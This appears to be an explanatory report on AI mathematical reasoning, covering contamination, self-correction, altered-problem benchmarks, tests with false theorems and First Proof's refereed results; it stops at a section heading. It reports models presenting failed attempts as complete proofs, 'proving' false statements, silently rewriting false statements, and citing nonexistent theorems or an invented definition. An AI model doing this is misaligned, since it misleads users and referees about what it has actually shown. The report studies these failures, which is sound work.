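# Novel reasoning by AI in mathematics and science, and what prompts for self-checking do to accuracy

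## What counts as correct, novel and reliable reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it answers questions by generating one word after another. Researchers have disputed for years whether such a system can reason, and both sides can cite results from 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in a formal language that a computer can check. The hypothesis is the most famous of the open problems that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists for that year. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), published two months before the announcement, examines what happens when models reconsider answers they have just given, without any new information. The accuracy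 of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% after it reconsidered its answers.

Some of this contrast comes from the models, since Qwen2.5-7B is a small system from 2024 and Alpöge used a far stronger one. But the two results also measure different things. A finished proof shows that some attempt succeeded, while Zhang's percentages show how often a procedure succeeds over a fixed set of tasks. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

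### Models, prompts and written working

Before a model processes any text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Liu's example is "un", "believ", "able"). The model takes the sequence so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In symbols, the model is a function p_θ from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts.

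A prompt is the text the model starts from: the question, any instructions and, in a longer conversation, everything that came before. Because θ is fixed after training, a prompt can change an answer only by changing the text that the model continues. The same is true of a request to double-check, where the model's first answer, right or wrong, becomes part of the prompt for the second.

Chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the instruction to think step by step, improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by rewarding correct results, that writes out such working without being told to. The first was OpenAI's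 o1 in 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether the written steps describe the computation that leads to the answer.

Many of the strongest mathematical results come from a model inside a harness, which is software that calls the model many times, splits up the work and checks the results. A very simple harness uses majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and keeps the most common one. Other harnesses run for days. Liu describes a combinatorics problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone made no progress. Danus, a harness that relied largely on models of the same generation, solved it in about five days. Credit for such a result belongs to the model and harness together, and a supposed comparison of two models can easily be a comparison of two harnesses.

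### Correctness, novelty and reliability

When a question has one short answer, a response is correct if it matches that answer. A proof is correct if every step holds. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the strict definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a finite list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the forms "A" and "A implies B". Hardly any mathematicians write proofs this way. Published proofs leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, so their correctness depends partly on a specialist's judgement that the missing steps exist.

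A correct proof may not be a new result. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Its solution to number 397 was correct, but the problem had already appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" on such a list roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) sorts 709 packets of AI-written work on questions from Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. The literature had already answered the question in 140 of them, and known results implied the answer in another 116.

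A new result may not contain a new idea. After the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728, a forum participant with a record of tracing earlier solutions searched for one and found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Liu nonetheless places the problem among the minor ones that were solved with known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment everyone had missed. They add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. Some recombinations should still count as new, because much human research consists of recombining known ideas.

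Grading a proof only for correctness does not show whether its reasoning is novel. Two problems from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions whose solutions nobody has yet published, illustrate this. One was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had published earlier. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that three systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's published proof into the new setting. Several solutions kept his terminology and even his labels without citing his paper. On the other problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

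Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. It makes a correct answer poor evidence of reasoning, since the model may be reproducing something it has seen before. How much the training data helps can vary, from containing the full solution to supplying only the techniques, as a university education does for a human mathematician. Test designers respond by altering familiar problems, using unpublished ones, or choosing problems that nobody has solved. The last two methods work only until somebody publishes a solution, because later models may train on it.

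Measuring reliability requires counting the attempts that go unreported. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that any claim about what AI can do in mathematics needs to specify which tools were used, on which tasks, at what expense, under how much human supervision and with what rate of success. Most public evidence omits several of these details, because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. To supply the denominator, they chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. The best model solved two, and the other four solved none. Results can also vary between attempts at the same problem. In further runs with larger budgets, the best model proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known statement about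 trees inside graphs, in one of three attempts. The proof is correct and settled an open question, but a user who tried only once would probably not have obtained it.

A low success rate does less harm if the system indicates which problems it failed to solve. A system that solves half of its problems and leaves the rest blank may well be more useful than one that solves 70% and gives confident but wrong answers to the rest, because the user doesn't have to look for the wrong answers. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks in its October test for this reason, so that systems had an incentive to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof.

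### Three ways of grading

A verifier is any person, program or model that checks whether an answer or a proof is correct. The simplest kind compares only the final answer with a known one, so it accepts lucky guesses and bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

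Models can also reach the right answer without a fully correct argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which Mahdavi and colleagues checked solutions to 455 olympiad-level problems by hand. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its whole argument was correct only 12.5% of the time. The share was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek R1 and two other models. These models are now old, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems, but grading only the final answer still misses faulty reasoning.

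Some problems can be solved by finding an object, such as a particular graph or polynomial, that a program can test directly, so the answer can be checked without a separate proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. The testing programs can also fail. Two problems were removed from an earlier benchmark of this kind in July 2026 because their programs would not have reliably recognised correct solutions.

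Expert referees read the argument itself. For the second batch of First Proof, thirty mathematicians graded 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three referees for each. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. A gap called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was so sure a specialist could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. Referees can also judge novelty, clarity and the treatment of earlier work, which can't be checked against an answer key.

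Expert judgement is slow and partly subjective, and AI-written proofs are hard to judge. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Tao would expect this because generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory. A human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty lies, and a uniformly polished text removes such signs. Experts are sometimes misled. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first believed its proof for one problem in the first batch was correct and later judged it incorrect.

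The third kind of verifier is a formal proof checker. Lean, the most widely used for this work, is a programming language in which an author can write a proof so that a small program checks every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, the reputation of its author, human or machine, no longer matters. But the formal statement may not match the question that people had asked. The wording of Erdős problem 741, for example, leaves open which of several definitions of the "density" of a set of numbers applies. An AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third. Such mismatches become a bigger problem as the number of proofs grows. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but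 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

A proof checker can also miss valid reasoning, because a model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean when the argument rests on standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. Nor can a checker judge whether a theorem is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows that a theorem's absence from the library doesn't establish novelty, because the library also omits trivial statements that an automated tool can prove at once and known results that exist only in ordinary papers.

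### Repair and damage in a second look

Self-correction means that a model reviews and possibly changes its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. Such information is called external feedback, and examples include a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a referee's report. A user who asks "are you sure?" without knowing the answer provides no external feedback. Researchers can easily provide it by accident in an experiment if they tell the model to try again only when its answer is wrong, because the instruction reveals the error. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that critics attributed some of the reported gains from self-correction to this use of known answers.

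Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly, and then reviews all ten. It corrects two of the four wrong answers and replaces two of the six right answers with wrong ones. The score stays at six out of ten, although four answers have changed. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects in review, here 2/4, or 50%. The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong, here 2/6, or about 33%.

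Zhang, who calls these the recovery rate and the harm rate, found a case in which accuracy rose sharply even though many right answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first solved 230 of 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones (35.0%) and made 44 of the 230 right ones wrong (19.1%). Overall, accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points.

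Papers use different denominators for these rates. Stav and colleagues report each kind of change as a share of all questions, so the two repairs in the imaginary test would appear in their tables as 20%. On a set of logic puzzles, they report that 32.5% of Mistral Large's answers changed from wrong to right. About 65% of its answers were wrong at the start, so its repair rate was about 50%.

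## Tests that alter familiar problems

Test designers can guard against contamination by using unpublished problems or by changing known ones. They might swap the names and numbers, add steps, or alter a premise so that the statement becomes false. A model that worked out the original answer should do about as well on a variant that needs the same work, so a drop in accuracy on such a variant suggests that familiarity with the problem raised the original score.

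That inference holds only if the variant is no harder. Bigger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and extra steps leave more room for slips, for people as well as for models. Scores also vary by chance. A model that can solve 90% of some kind of problem will often score as low as 87% or as high as 93% on a set of 100. Even a real drop is compatible with a good deal of reasoning, since a model that falls from 85% to 77% still solved 77% of problems it had never seen. A steady score is not conclusive either, because a model may have learned a whole type of problem in training, so that new numbers make no difference, and still fail when the structure changes.

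### New names, numbers and clauses

Early tests of this kind mostly built on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They checked carefully that the two sets were similar in difficulty. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

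The worst models nevertheless scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has also seen the test. More careful filtering of the training data could also explain the result, but Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

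In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. One template yields this question: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? If x is Friday's number and y is Saturday's, the answer is x + y + 2x, or 3x + y, regardless of the name and numbers used. Here it is 132 + 58 = 190.

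The altered problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Another question gave current shopping prices and added that prices had been 10% lower the year before. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, although the correct bill was $291.

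Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that changed the answer. In one question, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five models on the 100 original questions and on each kind of variant.

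| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps in their training data. The effect of new names and numbers is weak support for so broad a claim, because it was small for the stronger models and critics disputed whether it existed. The original analysis treated each model's score on the 100 old questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) replied that this score also has measurement error, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an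 appendix that the drops are not statistically significant if that error is included. The extra clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores but barely affected o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

The effect of the irrelevant remark is harder to dismiss, since every model in the table lost at least 15 points. Most of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues examined closely did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Part of the cause may be a habit of using every number given, which works well on school exercises because nearly every number is needed. Some of the altered questions are also a little ambiguous and might make a person hesitate, but the kiwi question is clear, and a careful solver should get it right. These scores are for models from 2024, so they don't show whether current models would make the same mistake.

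Models clearly depend less than they once did on having seen the exact problem, both at this level and well above it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on recent competitions. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 97% on each of two high-school competitions held that February. Their problems had little time to enter its training.

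### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

In June 2025 an Apple group that included several people from the GSM-Symbolic team altered problems in another way, by keeping the rules the same and increasing the size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the newer one. They suspected contamination and turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control.

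Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model ran 25 times at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens in the main comparisons.

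On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell steeply to zero or close to it. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight disks and never with nine. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less working, though they were well below their output limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out.

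*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had therefore marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also objected that some of the required answers were too long for the token limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and does not.

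In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main finding still held, because the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. Most collapsed on River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping at 24 moves. Lawsen concedes that most models had failed on the Tower of Hanoi before nine disks, far below the token limit, and proposes that they chose to stop. One published output did stop partway, stating that the pattern continues and the full list would be too long. But choosing to stop explains an incomplete list better than a wrong one, and with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

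Occasional errors could make a model's accuracy collapse suddenly as a puzzle grows, even if its grasp of the puzzle doesn't fail at a particular size. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. An answer of 255 moves is about 2,550 tokens long, so a model that errs on one token in a thousand would complete it correctly only about 8% of the time. Lawsen gives this formula but doubts that it describes real models, which can adapt to their limits. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token instead of sampling at random. Its accuracy still collapsed, one disk earlier. This test removes errors caused by unlucky draws, but not those that occur when the most probable token is wrong.

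Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise rate. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model can follow the steps itself. The two results are compatible, because the models could state a procedure that they could not reliably carry out step by step. For many purposes, the program is all a user needs. This distinction is less help in explaining the failures on River Crossing, which came at a size that a person can work through on paper. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data.

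Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's conclusions were wrong, that a quirk of training in now-obsolete models had caused the failures, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. OpenAI makes those models, and the article includes no scores for them on the four puzzles, though Bubeck did say that the results would be worth revisiting. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks that reasoning models mostly retrieve and combine patterns from their training, takes the collapse to mark the limit of that training. Newer models appear to have extended the limit, but unevenly, according to the article. On either account, the collapse at eight or nine disks applies to the models of early 2025. Bubeck's statement does not establish whether a newer model fails at some larger size, or how abruptly.

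### Shortcuts in visual puzzles, and games without instructions

Altering a problem can also show whether a model passed a test for the wrong reason. In a study by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, reported in Quanta Magazine, reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles that resemble analogies, but partly by using surface-level shortcuts instead of the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. Suppose, for example, that the largest shape disappears in each puzzle, and that the largest shape is always red. A solver that removes whatever is red will be right until it gets a picture in which the largest shape is blue. Designers who score only the answers can't tell which rule a solver used unless they include such a picture. Mitchell is concerned that people will want to rely on these systems in areas where nobody can easily check the result.

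ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation ARC Prize, goes further than altering a known puzzle. Its turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize calibrated the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

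The difference comes from the harness, mainly from what it lets the model retain from one turn of a game to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. If it leaves out something that matters later, it has to discover it again. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and to condense the conversation when it gets long. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

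OpenAI reported the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, and it fairly describes the product as OpenAI supplies it. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The pattern across settings suggests that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and that in the Standard harness it mainly loses its record of what it has already worked out. When its working was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions used, because a machine might need far more trial and error to reach the same result.

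Such results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat solutions they have seen, but they don't show that the same ability extends to all other tasks. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize declines to call the result proof of general intelligence.

### Requests to prove something false

The tendency of AI models to offer proofs of false statements has the clearest record of lasting into 2026 of any weakness that altered problems have exposed. To test for it, researchers change a true theorem so that it becomes false and ask the model for a proof. A good response refutes the statement or at least declines to prove it.

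In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with more than 600 competition problems from 2025. GPT-5-mini used each problem and its solution to write a false but plausible version. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then reworded or discarded the results, leaving 504. One of these, from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some positive k smaller than n, whenever a real polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ divides P, the product of its coefficients is zero. Contestants had to prove that P has a nonreal root, whereas the altered task is to prove that all its roots are real.

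The polynomial P = x² + 1, with k = 1, refutes the altered version. No real polynomial of degree one divides x² + 1, so its only divisors of the form a₁x + a₀ are constants, for which a₁ = 0 and therefore a₀a₁ = 0. The condition holds, but the roots, i and −i, are not real. A solver who tried the simplest cases before starting on a proof would find this counterexample quickly.

GPT-5, the best of ten models, produced a "proof" for 29.0% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. (A panel of three calls to GPT-5-mini classified the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.) On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. Lack of skill therefore explains only part of the failure, since the model sometimes "proved" the opposite of a theorem it could prove. When Petrov and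 colleagues edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, the rates of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Telling models to check first whether the problem was valid helped, though unevenly. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points, the largest improvement of any model. Most of the gains came from responses in which the model corrected the statement and proved the true version without telling the user that the original was wrong.

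The newest figures come from BrokenArXiv, a test in *Beyond Benchmarks* that applies the same idea to research mathematics. Its 87 false statements derive from papers posted between February and April 2026. Some reverse an implication, for example, and others restate a conjecture that the paper disproves. The score is the percentage of statements that the model did not claim to prove, so higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that training can reduce the weakness, but GPT-5.5 still claimed to have proved more than a quarter of the false statements. The figures predate GPT-6. Skill at proving true theorems offers little protection, since GPT-5.4 claimed to prove most of the false statements despite earning 95.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

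A model can get full marks on a test made up only of false statements by rejecting everything. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to judge whether statements from research papers are true, and its score on one version of BrokenArXiv rose from 40.4% to 86.9%. But when they gave it 200 true and 200 false statements, it labelled 79% of the false ones false and also 51.5% of the true ones. The model had learned something about mathematics, but it had also become more inclined to label any statement false.

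GPT-5.5's score is unlikely to have the same explanation. It scored 98.2% on the olympiad, which required it to prove true statements, so it doesn't simply refuse, but olympiad problems are different from the research statements in BrokenArXiv. A firmer answer would need a test that mixes true and false research statements without telling the model which is which.

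## Unpublished mathematics problems graded by experts

In March 2025, a group that included the three BrokenMath researchers tested several reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They ran the models within hours of the problems' release, too soon for them to have been in the training data, and had experts grade the full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%. The models usually presented their failed attempts as finished proofs.

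Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts first had to translate the problems into the systems' formal languages. The 2025 models read the problems in English. The jump in scores between March and July 2025 overstates how fast any one system improved, because *Proof or Bluff?* tested publicly available models, while the companies used versions they had not yet released.

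An olympiad problem has a fairly short solution that a gifted pupil can find in a few hours, and graders can mark attempts against a scheme written for that problem. The scheme in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), for example, awards 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for a proof with one small defect, and 0 to 2 for most incomplete attempts at hard problems. Research questions have no such scheme, and the tools for answering them may be scattered across decades of papers.

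### How First Proof chooses problems and grades proofs

First Proof poses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published, so referees can compare an AI system's proof with a human proof the system could not have read. For the first batch, eleven mathematicians contributed ten statements, which Liu describes as lemmas from their current work. According to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the questions came out on 5 February 2026 and the solutions on 13 February, after AI companies and anyone else interested had tried them for a week.

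That batch has no official score. The organisers had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board for discussing solutions. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that the organisers could not always tell how much of the work a person had done. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

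The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. They asked contributors for a problem that needed some non-standard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared on the internet or in any public forum. Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard the problem had been. They promised not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. They also promised to discuss the problem with AI systems only through a service that retained no data, since a company might otherwise train on the conversation.

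The contributors used that service to try their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate questions. The organisers dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems. This filtering probably made the test somewhat harder for language models than an unfiltered set of similar problems. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, was not used for filtering because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention.

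Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system on a rented server. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return written solutions, with no human input after the start. Only systems built on publicly available models could enter. This rule excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The scores show what a member of the public with enough money could have obtained, but give little information about the strongest systems inside the companies.

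The thirty referees, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. They knew each solution only by a random animal name. The organisers told them to give most weight to correctness, and to rate any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict per solution. A verdict of "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions" counted as a pass.

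### Scores and costs in the June batch

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it; the UCLA Moonshot Harness; and Princeton's Momus. The verdicts and costs below come from Abouzaid and colleagues.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
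|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil received nine verdicts because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers kept it from producing anything on Problem 6. Momus's developers found signs of timeouts or similar faults in at least four of its calls, so its score may understate what the design can do.

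News accounts disagree about ProofCouncil's score. Castelvecchi gives six, while Howlett gives "six or seven" and attributes the range to answers on the edge of passing. First Proof's press release for the third batch also implies seven, by describing a score of nine as two more than before. The published verdicts support six, and Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, who built the system, also count six in *ProofCouncil* (2026). Borderline grading can't explain a seventh, because no referee recommended a pass for any of the three solutions that failed. The seventh is more likely Problem 6, which ProofCouncil didn't solve. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it without the server errors, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

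Three of the four systems used the same main model, which makes the value of a harness easier to judge. UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT failed and missed one because of the outage. It kept revising each proof until its critic accepted it or the time or money ran out, so about 61% of its spending went to the three problems it attempted but did not solve.

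### What the referees found

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the other three tended to be further from anything in the literature, either in subject or in the ideas used in the proof, but were not clearly harder.

The contributors' estimates of difficulty support this. Problem 6, about a kind of grid associated with a tree, came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians. ChatGPT solved it for $11 with an essentially flawless proof that followed their general strategy. The comparison is a little unfair to the mathematicians, because they spent part of those months discovering what they could prove, while the systems received the finished statement. Problem 4 asks how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch surfaces. Larry Guth solved it in about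 two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress. ProofCouncil came closest, with a partial solution that contained some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one.

Four of the problems asked whether a statement was true instead of asking for a proof, so a system gained nothing by automatically trying to prove whatever it was given. On Problem 7, all four systems found a counterexample, as the contributors had after a few hours. On Problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer.

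Some of the failures would be hard for a non-specialist to detect. In its solution to the problem about a heat equation, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding from every starting point, but it holds only from almost every one (all but a set of probability zero). The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptional points, and the referees thought that only an expert would easily spot the mistake. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth that the paper does not contain. The supposed theorem was essentially equivalent to the one ChatGPT had to prove, and it deduced the answer from it in a few lines. Momus based its solution to Problem 10 on an invented definition, for which it cited a paper older than the concept.

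The prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT's errors. It told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, which discouraged partial answers. ProofCouncil, by contrast, stated that it had not proved the main result of Problem 4, and UCLA's harness acknowledged the gap in its attempt at the heat equation. But the systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the prompt.

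Even correct solutions often failed to credit earlier work. Referees flagged absent or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. On Problem 1, about the symmetries of infinite structures, they named three papers that both UCLA's harness and ChatGPT should have cited. One referee thought it reasonably likely that the idea had come directly from one of those papers. If so, the solution, though correct, is less original than it appears.

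### A partial answer that passed

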